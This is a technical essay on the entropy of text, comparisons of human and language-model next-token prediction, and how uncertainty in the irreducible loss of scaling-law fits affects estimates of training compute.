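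The case for a positive rate is that writers keep making new choices. If a writer makes one yes-or-no choice per 100 characters that nobody could predict from any amount of earlier text, the rate is at least 0.01 bits per character. The rate could be zero only if such choices kept becoming rarer without end. That is conceivable for one infinitely long work, but much harder to believe for a corpus of separate documents, because each document brings a new subject and often a new writer.

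Code lengths are upper bounds on the entropy of text, so they can show that the entropy is below some value but not that it is above zero. If code length stops falling as context grows, as it does for poetry, the models may simply have stopped making good use of the additional context.

Scaling laws don't settle whether h is zero either. Dębowski's 2025 paper derives them from Hilberg's hypothesis, and in his derivation the loss falls towards h in both cases. With β = 0.8, the simplest version of the theory gives exponents of 0.2 for training text and 0.25 for parameters. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are 0.37 and 0.35, so the theory doesn't yet predict the measured curves well.

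### Fitting a floor to the context curves

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, fitted a positive floor to Scheibner and colleagues' published curves. In his theory, each document follows a grammar with hidden settings, which earlier text gradually reveals. New grammatical rules appear less and less often, so the benefit of further context shrinks roughly as a power of the context length. He read the data off the published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand to match the long-context end.

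| Model | Text | Fitted floor, nats per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Web pages | 2.35 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 | Web pages | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 | Web pages | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| DCLM | Web pages | 2.70 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 | Wikipedia | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 | Poetry | 3.28 | 1.20 |

The last column converts the per-token values using the characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured. (The paper's own per-character column appears to have the values for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and DCLM in the wrong rows.)

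The fits are good over most of the range, but for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 the measured values are still falling at the longest contexts, where the fitted curves have nearly flattened. The four floors for web pages differ by up to 0.13 bits per character, although the text is the same. Each floor describes what one model would reach with unlimited context, so at most one could equal the entropy rate. A larger model would probably go below them all.

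A fit without a floor can match such data almost as well, as an invented example shows. Let n be the context length in characters, and take two curves for the code length in bits per character:

With a floor: 0.72 + 0.04 (n/1,000)^−0.64

Without a floor: 0.76 (n/1,000)^−0.0175

| Context in characters | With a floor | Without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 10,000 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
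| 100,000 | 0.722 | 0.701 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.720 | 0.673 |
| no limit | 0.720 | 0 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 characters, the curves differ by less than 0.006, while De Giuli puts the noise in the published data at about 0.02. Even at 100,000 characters, the difference is about as large as the noise. The two curves have different limits, but this would hardly matter in practice, because on the curve without a floor, halving the code length from 0.73 would take a context about 10¹⁷ times longer than 10,000 characters.

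Differences in context length matter much more at the lengths that developers use. A model trained on fixed-length windows predicts the first tokens of each window with very little context and the last tokens with a lot, and its reported loss is the average over all of them. Suppose the loss after k tokens of context is 2.40 + 3.7k^−0.64 nats, which is close to De Giuli's fit for OLMo 2 on web pages. The average is then 2.66 nats per token for a window of 256 tokens, 2.51 for 1,024 and 2.45 for 4,096. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 lowers the average by about half the gap between the two Chinchilla floors.

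An irreducible term fitted to models with the same context window therefore applies only to that window length. More data or parameters would not take the loss below the best average possible with that much context, but a longer window could. For example, the 0.593 bits per byte that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated is an estimate for 512 bytes of context, not for English in general.

### An entropy from the structure of a text

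Zhong and colleagues tried to derive the entropy from the way a text divides into parts. A story consists of a few large episodes, each episode of smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. They model this as a random process in which a text of N tokens divides into at most K parts, with every placement of the divisions equally likely, and each part divides again in the same way.

For example, when K = 2, a text of three tokens can divide into parts of sizes 3 and 0, 0 and 3, 2 and 1, or 1 and 2. A part that receives all the tokens doesn't divide again. Choosing among these four options contributes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Half of the time, one part has two tokens and can divide in three ways, which adds half of ln 3, or 0.55 nats. The total is 1.94 nats. For long texts, the total grows in proportion to length, at about 2.5 nats per token for K = 4.

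That is close to the measured loss of 2.56 nats per token on the Reddit stories. The researchers chose K without using this loss, by having language models divide the texts into coherent parts and comparing the sizes of the parts with those the random process produces for different values of K. The best match was K = 2 for children's stories written by a language model, 3 for children's stories written by people, 4 for the Reddit stories, and 6 for modern poetry. The measured losses rise with K and lie close to the predictions.

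It isn't clear why the two should agree so closely. The theory contains no words, grammar or facts, and its entropy measures only how many ways there are to divide a text. If a fixed procedure turned each text into a tree of parts, the text would determine its tree, so the entropy of the real trees would be a lower bound on the entropy of the texts. Together with the language model's upper bound, this would confine the entropy to a very narrow range.

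However, Zhong and colleagues calculated the entropy of the random trees, not the real ones. Real divisions follow clauses and sentences, so the real trees may be much more predictable than random ones with parts of similar sizes. The researchers also acknowledge that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest parts divide, which their comparison of sizes tests only roughly. The method is also too coarse to distinguish between floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, because K can only be a whole number. K = 2 gives about 1.1 nats per token, and each step from there to K = 4 adds about 0.7 on average.

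### The entropy of single tokens

Badger and Neligeorge wanted a better bound than an ordinary language model gives for the same amount of training. In their design, one network reads a whole passage, including the tokens still to be predicted, and compresses it into a short list of numbers. A second network then predicts the passage token by token, using these numbers as a hint. The total code length is the size of the hint plus the second network's remaining loss. This is a valid code because someone with the second network could reconstruct the passage from it.

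The hint adds half a bit, or 0.35 nats, per token, because it uses 64 numbers of 8 bits each for 1,024 tokens. After training on 33 billion tokens, the second network's loss on full-length passages was 2.30 nats, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary model. Adding the hint brings the total to 2.64, slightly worse than the ordinary model. Badger and Neligeorge predict that their design would overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens, because its loss was falling faster. They lacked the computing power to test it at large scale.

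They also estimate a value for each token. The hint contains information about the whole passage, so nobody can read off how much of it concerns a particular token. They therefore calculate the code length of a passage that ends with the token, and subtract the code length of the same passage without it:

H(token | earlier text) = H(earlier text and token) − H(earlier text)

This identity is exact for true entropies, but the measured code lengths are only upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the token's entropy. If the code length is 20 nats too high for the longer passage and 22 nats too high for the shorter one, the estimate for the token is 2 nats too low, which is a large error when a typical token takes about 2.5 nats.

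The estimates also don't match those of an ordinary model very well. When Badger and Neligeorge compared the two sets of estimates token by token, using models with nearly the same total compression, one set accounted for only 33% of the variation in the other. Their method is unreliable for about the first 100 tokens of a passage, and it requires a separate run of the model for every token.

Even a perfect version would give only an ideal predictor's loss on the token that happened to appear, not the entropy at that position. In the "tea or coffee" example, an ideal predictor has a loss of 0.29 nats when the writer chooses "tea" and 1.39 nats for "coffee". The entropy, 0.56 nats, is the average of these losses over many writers.

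The estimates did have a practical use. Badger and Neligeorge trained a small model on so little text that it would normally start to memorize it, and used each token's estimated value as the target for its loss instead of pushing every loss towards zero. Together with dropout, a standard method against memorization, this lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.44 to 3.28 nats per token. The improvement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since even rough information about which tokens are hard to predict could discourage memorization.

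## How people compare with language models at predicting the next token

Researchers can calculate a language model's loss directly, but people can't list 50,000 probabilities for each token, so researchers have to estimate human loss from indirect evidence. One often-quoted estimate puts human perplexity at about 12 per word, although it doesn't come from asking people to predict words.

### The claim that people have a perplexity of 12

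Omohundro's *Numenta Research Meeting* (2020), a talk about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, is a common source for the human perplexity figure. According to *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, the talk gave a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make people's loss 0.54 nats per word lower.

The 12 comes from Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They trained 24 models, ranging from counts of three-word sequences (trigrams) to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on newspaper text. They then gave each model the first eight words of 400 real sentences and had it finish each sentence by repeatedly adding its most probable next word. Paid judges rated the real and generated sentences on a scale from 0 (clearly unhuman) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score was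 the number of its sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0.

| Source of the endings | Perplexity per word | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model, all training data | 112.2 | 0.16 |
| Two-layer LSTM, smaller | 39.8 | 2.91 |
| One-layer LSTM, no dropout | 37.5 | 2.60 |
| One-layer LSTM, 50% dropout | 35.9 | 1.54 |
| Two-layer LSTM, larger | 33.6 | 3.51 |
| Real sentences | 12 (extrapolated) | 7.95 |

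Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores, with perplexity on a logarithmic scale, and extended it until it reached a score of 7.95, at a perplexity of 12.

The curve fits the 24 models well, but the real sentences scored more than twice as high as the best model, so the estimate depends on the curve's shape far beyond the models' range. For example, two of the LSTMs have perplexities of 63.2 and 33.6 and scores of 1.36 and 3.51. A straight line through these two points on the same logarithmic scale reaches the real sentences' score of 7.95 at a perplexity of about 9, while a power law reaches it at about 19. The scores are also noisy where the extrapolation starts. The two one-layer LSTMs in the table differ only in dropout, but the one with the better perplexity scored much worse.

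A deeper problem is that the judges were rating writing. The generated endings depend only on which word a model ranks first, so flattening its probabilities without changing their order would change its perplexity but not its endings. At best, 12 is the perplexity at which a model's endings would look as human as real ones, which is closer to a target for writing indistinguishable from a person's than to a human predictive loss.

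Shen and colleagues supported their figure with Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of English, which gives a per-word perplexity of 11.8 at 0.648 bits per letter and 5.5 letters per word. But his upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter gives 142, so the check would have supported almost any answer between 12 and 142. The lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser, so it can't show how well real people predict.

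A smaller problem with the comparison to GPT-3 is that the human and GPT-3 perplexities come from different collections of text. Shlegeris and colleagues think this matters little in practice, since GPT-2 had similar perplexities on both. They also discuss OpenAI's claim that people have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting one word from a broad context. OpenAI gave no source, and the test's designers chose words that can be guessed from the context, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text.

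### Guessing the most likely token

Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments using text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In the simpler one, players guessed each token of a passage in turn, seeing the correct token after each guess. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and members of a Facebook group. All were paid $30 an hour, and together they made 18,530 guesses.

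Human players guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice made little visible difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had trained on the test passages. The training data for GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J was the Pile, which may include some of OpenWebText. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore compared these models' accuracy on the Pile's training text and on text held out from training:

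| Model | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on held-out text | Perplexity per token on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% | 17.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 12.5 |

The accuracies are almost identical, so memorization can't explain a lead of nearly 20 percentage points.

Tokenization is a more serious difficulty, because a player who correctly expects the word "unhappiness" still has to know whether the tokenizer starts it with "un", "unh" or something else. The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, but it couldn't show players how a word would be split. Players also couldn't enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers left out the 6.3% of questions that required them.

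Recalculating the scores using only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, shrank the gap between people and models considerably. Unfamiliar tokens probably explain part of the original gap, so the unfiltered comparison favours models. But the filter also removes many rare names, and models can estimate how common each name is better than people can because they are trained on far more text than any person has read. The filtered comparison may therefore favour people.

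Other studies found similar human accuracies. Shlegeris and colleagues report that Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used the transcript of a podcast and got 28% for an ensemble of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2. GPT-2 was ahead even though combining 50 people should raise human accuracy. Its 8-point lead was much smaller than GPT-3's 27-point lead on web pages, but GPT-2 is a weaker model and the text was speech. In a 1997 experiment by Owens and colleagues, eight people filled in missing words with 26% accuracy, even though they could also see the words after the gap.

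These results are another reason to doubt the perplexity of 12. Shen and colleagues used the same extrapolation to estimate that a human-level predictor's first guess would be right 40.5% of the time. People who were tested were right between 26% and 30% of the time, though on other kinds of text.

### Estimating a human loss from comparisons

Accuracy, like the guess counts in Shannon's game, doesn't measure how sure a player is, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated players' probabilities in their other experiment. They showed 54 people the start of a web page, up to 120 tokens, and two candidates for the next token. The players chose one of 11 percentages to show how strongly they favoured one candidate over the other.

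The method recovers a probability from such comparisons. Let y be the token that came next and h(x) the probability a person gives to token x. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

1/h(y) = Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each ratio h(x)/h(y), written r(x, y) below, is something a person can estimate by comparing two tokens. But there are about 50,000 of them for every position in the text.

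Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers drew a small sample of tokens from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. If GPT-2-small gives token x the probability g(x), dividing each ratio by g(x) corrects for how often x is drawn. Multiplying both sides by g(y) then gives

g(y)/h(y) = average over draws of [g(y)/g(x)] × r(x, y)

This second step makes the estimate less noisy because every term is close to 1 when the person and GPT-2-small roughly agree. The logarithm of the left side is the person's loss on the token minus GPT-2-small's loss. Averaging this difference over many positions and adding GPT-2-small's known loss gives the human loss.

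An invented vocabulary of three words shows the calculation. Suppose the next word was "tea":

| Word | Person's probability h | Model's probability g | Ratio r to "tea" | Term in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| water | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The model draws "tea" 60% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%, so the average term is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.24 = 1.2. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18, which equals the person's loss of 0.69 nats minus the model's 0.51.

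### Rewarding honest ratios

The players knew that GPT-2 had produced one of the two candidates, which could distort their answers. Someone who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like people would have no way to tell which candidate was real and would answer 50% every time. In the formula, constant answers of 50% mean that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so this player's score would show no knowledge of English.

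Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the reward. A player who gives candidate x a probability p receives g(x) log p if x was the real token, and g(y) log(1 − p) if y was. For x to be real and y generated, the text has to continue with x while the model produces y, which has a probability proportional to h(x)g(y). The expected reward is therefore proportional to

h(x)g(y) × g(x) log p + h(y)g(x) × g(y) log(1 − p)

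Both terms contain the factor g(x)g(y), so the model's probabilities don't affect which p is best. The best p is h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), which makes the odds p/(1 − p) equal to h(x)/h(y), the ratio used in the estimate.

Under this rule, the answer with the highest expected reward can differ from what the player believes. With the numbers above, suppose the candidates are "tea" and "water". The model often produces "tea" and rarely produces "water", so a player who knows both sets of probabilities should think there is only a 29% chance that "tea" is the real word. But the player maximizes expected reward by answering 71%, because the reward for being right about "tea" is six times as large.

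Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the website's wording probably added to the confusion. The question was how confident they were that a token was the one in the original text, which leads to an answer of 29%, but the instructions said to imagine that the other candidate had been picked at random from all tokens, which leads to 71%. Players who answered the question literally would have given ratios that don't match their real expectations.

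### The result and its errors

People did worse than the language models. Shlegeris and colleagues chart the perplexities and describe the difference as much larger than 0.5 bits per token. A difference of 0.5 bits alone would make perplexity 1.4 times as high. They conclude that people are worse than GPT-2-small at giving calibrated probabilities for one token against another. The abstract names GPT-2-large as a model that beat people, but the experiment's description lists only GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and a 14-million-parameter model the researchers trained themselves.

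The data come from 1,640 comparisons at only 120 positions in the text. Nineteen people completed one set of 40 questions, and 11 completed another set of 80. Losses vary a lot between tokens, so 120 positions leave a wide margin of error. If the standard deviation were 3 nats, for example, two standard errors would be about 0.55 nats, enough to multiply or divide the perplexity by 1.7. Human perplexity stayed above the models' when the researchers repeatedly discarded a random half of the players, so the result doesn't depend on a few bad players.

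Using few draws per position makes the loss estimate too low. In the three-word example, a sample of ten draws misses "water" about a third of the time, and the average term without it is 1.07 instead of 1.2. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this error on their 14-million-parameter model, whose true loss is 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2-small's. With about 40 draws per position, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low. The human estimates used fewer draws, so their error could be larger. The error grows as people's predictions differ more from GPT-2-small's. It makes people look better than they are, so correcting it would widen the gap.

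Other errors make people look worse. One is that the researchers combined answers from different people as if everyone had the same probabilities. Suppose one player gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05. Their losses are 0.69 and 3.00 nats, which average 1.84. The formula instead averages 1/h, where h is the probability a player gives the correct token, and then takes the logarithm. The average of 2 and 20 is 11, which gives a loss of 2.40 nats. Disagreement between players therefore raises the estimate above their average loss.

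Limiting players to 11 answers has a similar effect. The lowest was 1%, so nobody could report that one token was a thousand times less likely than the other. For example, a player may be certain of the correct token, to which GPT-2-small gives a probability of 0.3. If the other candidate is absurd and has a model probability of 0.001, the term should be zero, but an answer of 1% makes it (0.3/0.001)/99, or about 3. One such term in ten draws is enough to make the player seem only about 50% sure.

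To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 values. With coarser rounding, the models' perplexities rose significantly while the human perplexity hardly changed. This suggests the models' advantage depended partly on fine distinctions between probabilities that people didn't make even when the website let them.

Poor calibration probably accounts for part of the human loss too, as Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge. A predictive loss should include calibration errors, but people may have a better sense of what comes next than their stated percentages reflect, and a different game might reveal more of that knowledge.

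The two experiments have different weaknesses. Calibration can't affect the guessing game, because players only name a token. Unfamiliar tokens should matter less in the comparison game, because players see both candidates, and keeping only the 84 positions where the correct token was a word didn't change the conclusion. A single flaw in the method therefore can't easily explain both results, although the exact size of the human loss remains very uncertain.

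The published claims also became more cautious. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues said that people were worse than a two-layer model at comparing tokens. In the 2024 version, they make the comparison with GPT-2-small instead, and allow that some people might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. They consider it very unlikely that even the best people could beat much larger models. Nobody has tested people who trained for years, as professional chess or Go players do, and five hours of practice is weak evidence about what such training could achieve.

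### Prediction without a game

Some critics of the experiments argued online that the task was unnatural, because people don't read in tokens and a language model doesn't have to look at a screen and choose an answer. They suggested that the brain may predict language much better than a person can report. The game would then measure how well people turn their expectations into answers, and a poor score would be weak evidence that the expectations themselves were poor.

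People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times can test this without asking readers to report anything. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare reading times with the probabilities from language models. Among earlier models, the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched how long people spent on each word. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. This reversal appears both when readers press a key to reveal each word and when a camera tracks their eyes.

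If readers' hidden predictions were as good as a large model's, the large model's probabilities should match their reading times best. Oh and Linzen conclude that current models predict words far better than readers do, and they attribute this to memory. A typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. A model that has seen "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" many times will give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers won't expect it. In one analysis, models predicted names like this much better than readers did, and the gap was greater for larger models.

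Models also have better memory for the current text than people do. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) asked people to predict words in passages that contained repeated sections. People's predictions were close to GPT-2's when a section first appeared, but soon diverged from them when it was repeated. The game with two candidates gave players at most 120 tokens of context, which left little room for this advantage to matter. People should be at a greater disadvantage in longer documents, where code lengths keep falling as the context grows.

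Reading times reflect more than prediction, however. People slow down sharply at sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty. Some of the mismatch could come from how people work out a sentence's structure. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence for their memory explanation observational and preliminary, and recommend experiments that vary what readers know and have to remember.

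Reading times can't be converted into a human loss in nats. For each language model, researchers fit a line to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprise adds to reading time. The fit shows which words readers find relatively surprising, but not the probability they gave to any of them.

Another method is to ask many people to continue the same sentence and treat the share who give each word as its probability. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* compared three models with such answers and found that the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially words with specific content such as nouns. This result doesn't show whether people or models predict the original text better. The shares also don't give a usable loss. With 41 people, the smallest share above zero is 1/41, which gives a loss of 3.7 nats, and a word that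 nobody guessed has a probability of zero and an infinite loss. Oh and Linzen estimate that measuring differences between unlikely words would take many millions of participants.

### Predicting and writing are different skills

People can write more coherent text than GPT-2 without being better at predicting text, though many readers expected them to be better at both. A writer, such as a novelist choosing a name, needs only one of the continuations that a predictor has to allow for. Shlegeris and colleagues add that predictors have to learn details that don't affect how coherent a text seems, such as whether an author prefers "big" or "large", or where they put commas. Predicting web pages can also require more factual knowledge than one person could remember.

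Small advantages on many tokens can outweigh a serious mistake. Suppose a model predicts style and word frequency better than a person, which lowers its loss by 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats over a 1,000-token article. Suppose it also misses that a witness has died, and gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001 where the person gives 0.5. The model's loss on that token is 6.2 nats higher than the person's, but its total loss is still about 44 nats lower. Any reader would notice the same kind of mistake if the model were writing the article and included an interview with the witness after their death.

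The first version of the paper adds that a model trained to write coherently, instead of to predict all human text, would need to learn only one good way of continuing. It could use its parameters differently, so a model of a given size should write better and predict worse. Low loss is therefore not the same as good writing, and minimizing loss is not the most direct way to get good writing, although prediction is easy to train because there is so much text.

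Even GPT-2-small was probably better at predicting the next token than the ordinary people who played the prediction game, although its writing was plainly worse than theirs. Human predictive loss is therefore a poor target for forecasting when models will be able to do human work. A forecaster who wants to know when a model can replace a human writer needs a target based on the text the model produces.

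## From a target loss to training compute

A forecaster can use a fitted scaling law to estimate the training compute needed to reach a target loss. The first step is to calculate the lowest loss achievable at each compute budget, and the second is to find the budget at which that loss equals the target. In the second step, small errors in the irreducible term E lead to very large errors in the compute estimate.

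### The compute-optimal frontier

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* finds the best split by minimizing the predicted loss, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, under this constraint.

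Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%, which leaves the compute almost unchanged. The parameter term A/N^α shrinks by about α percent, and the data term B/D^β grows by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the left side is greater, the developer should use a larger model and less text, and if the right side is greater, the reverse. Combining this condition with ND = C/6 gives the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest fitted loss at each budget. In the form that Zhao and Ren derive, it is

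L − E = K (C/6)^−γ

γ = αβ/(α + β)

K = (α + β) (A/β)^(β/(α+β)) (B/α)^(α/(α+β))

E stays the same because it doesn't depend on N or D. The frontier exponent γ is only about half of α or β because added compute has to increase both parameters and data. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to halve both terms by multiplying N by 2^(1/α) and D by 2^(1/β). With the refitted Chinchilla values, these factors are 7.3 and 6.7, so compute rises 49-fold.

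| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues, refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| K | 814 | 1,968 |
| Increase in compute that halves L − E | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The two frontiers are almost the same where there are data. They differ by at most 0.018 nats per token from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, the range of the fixed budgets in the Chinchilla experiments.

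A developer doesn't need to find the best split exactly. Besiroglu and colleagues find that for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, their refit is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 training tokens per parameter. Its central values put the optimum at about 16 for 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, a developer who chose 4 would need about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, and one who chose 40 would need about 8% more. These increases are much smaller than the effect of an error in E.

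### Reading the curve backwards

Solving the frontier for compute gives

C = 6 [K/(L − E)]^(1/γ)

The exponent 1/γ is 6.5 for the original fit and 5.6 for the refit, so compute rises as roughly the sixth power of 1/(L − E). To see what an error in E does, take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate, holding K and γ fixed:

d ln C / dE = 1/(γ(L − E))

Raising the floor E has the same effect on required compute as lowering the target by the same amount, because only the distance between them matters. The effect grows without limit as the target approaches E. With γ = 0.178, if the target is 0.10 nats above the floor and the floor turns out to be 0.01 nats higher, the required compute rises by a factor of 1.8. If the target is 0.02 nats above the floor, the same error halves the distance and multiplies compute by 49.

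### The same targets under two fits

The next table puts the unrounded coefficients of both fits into the formula. Neither paper publishes these figures, which are in arithmetic operations.

| Target loss, nats per token | Original fit | Refit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| 1.95 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 630 |
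| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | never | – |
| 1.75 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | never | – |

For comparison, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3.1, one of the largest models whose developer has published both its size and its amount of training text, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule therefore gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.85 under the original fit but about a hundredth of the compute needed under the refit.

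The two fits also call for very different models. For a loss of 1.90, the original fit recommends 52 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens, and the refit recommends 460 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion tokens. For 1.85 the refit needs 6.5 trillion parameters and 96 trillion tokens. (These losses apply to Chinchilla's text and tokenizer, so they can't be compared with the loss that Meta measured for Llama.)

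The refit describes the reconstructed data better, so its column gives the better estimates. But most of the targets require extrapolating far beyond the data. On the refit, reaching a loss of 1.90 takes 7,000 times the largest fixed compute budget in the Chinchilla experiments, and reaching 1.85 takes more than a million times that budget.

The refit's figures in the table also depend heavily on leaving out five outliers, as Besiroglu and colleagues did in their main fit. With the outliers included, E is 1.89, which puts a target of 1.85 out of reach. A target of 1.90 is then only 0.01 above E and takes about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Because the paper gives this E to only two decimal places, the compute needed could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10³⁰ operations. Even the low end of that range is more than a thousand times the figure in the table.

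### What a standard error of 0.03 does

The refit's E has a standard error of 0.03. The simplest way to estimate the effect on compute is to shift E by 0.03 in each direction and hold the other parameters fixed. For a target loss of 1.90, raising E multiplies the required compute by 12, and lowering E divides it by 5.7. Raising E has the larger effect because the required compute becomes more sensitive to E as E approaches the target.

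This overstates the effect, because in a real fit a higher irreducible loss comes with larger exponents. Varying the other parameters one at a time has the same problem. Changing β by its standard error of 0.02 changes the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.90 about fivefold, but only because B is held fixed.

Besiroglu and colleagues publish a standard error for each parameter but not the correlations between them. Comparing the two fits suggests a rough substitute for those correlations. At 10²⁰ operations, near the middle of the experiments' range, both frontiers give a loss of 2.553. The loss also falls at nearly the same rate there, by 0.133 nats per unit of ln C in the original fit and 0.131 in the refit. The difference between the fits is therefore close to the effect of changing E while holding the loss and slope at 10²⁰ operations fixed.

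Let R₀ be the reducible loss at 10²⁰ operations, R the reducible loss at the target, and s₀ the slope at 10²⁰. Since s₀ = γR₀, a higher E makes R₀ smaller and γ larger. The sensitivity becomes

d ln C / dE = [R₀/R − 1 − ln(R₀/R)] / s₀

If only E changes, only the first term in the brackets remains. The other two terms reduce the sensitivity because the larger exponent makes the loss fall faster beyond the data. For a target of 1.90, they lower it from 68 to 43 per nat. Close to the floor, R₀/R is so large that the other terms hardly matter, so the correlation does little to reduce the sensitivity.

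The next table varies E by one standard error in each direction, from 1.787 to 1.847. In the last column, γ varies with E, from 0.171 to 0.186.

| Target loss | Central estimate | Range if E moves alone | Range if γ moves with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ to 6.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²³ |
| 1.90 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
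| 1.85 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 9.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10³³ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 8.4 × 10³² |

At a target loss of 2.00, the compute estimate is useful, with a range of about twofold. At 1.90, the range is about 16-fold even with the correlation. At 1.85, it is more than a millionfold, so the central estimate is almost useless to a forecaster.

One standard error is also a narrow range. If the error in E follows a normal distribution, there is about a one in seven chance that E is above 1.85, in which case no amount of compute reaches the target. Any chance of this, however small, makes the average required compute infinite. A forecaster can still report a median and the probability that the target is unreachable.

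The last column treats E and γ as perfectly correlated and ignores any error in the loss and slope at 10²⁰ operations. A better method would calculate C separately from each of the 4,000 bootstrap refits behind the published standard errors. This would account for all the correlations, including those involving A and B, but would still assume that the formula has the right shape.

### An extrapolation from GPT-3

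Forecasters were converting losses into compute before anyone had a usable floor for language. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-3, asks how much more compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. The calculation starts from a trend line published with GPT-3:

L = 2.57 C^−0.048

The compute C is in petaflop-days, and the fit has no constant term. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, for which the fit gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person, which would put human loss at 0.86. Under the fit, reaching that loss would take 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3, or about 7 × 10²⁹ operations.

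The arithmetic is correct. Halving the loss on a power law with exponent 0.048 takes 2^(1/0.048), or 1.9 million, times as much compute, wherever the curve starts. The other 0.3 million comes from rounding half of 1.73 down to 0.86. An exponent of 0.050 would give 1.0 million.

Gwern then turned the multiple into dates. If the compute used in the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would reach the required amount in about 2027. If developers instead waited for compute to get cheaper, with its cost halving every 16 months, a training run that would have cost $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break down soon. Growth does seem to have slowed a great deal. At the earlier rate, compute would have grown more than 17,000-fold in four years, but Llama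 3.1, released about four years after GPT-3, used only about 116 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Adding a floor

The estimated training compute is much larger if the loss has a floor. The curves in the table below all have the same loss and slope as the GPT-3 trend line at GPT-3, but they level off at different values.

| Floor, nats per token | Compute to reach 0.86, in multiples of GPT-3 |
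|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 million |
| 0.5 | 85 million |
| 0.7 | 12 billion |
| 0.8 | 24 trillion |
| 0.86 or higher | never |

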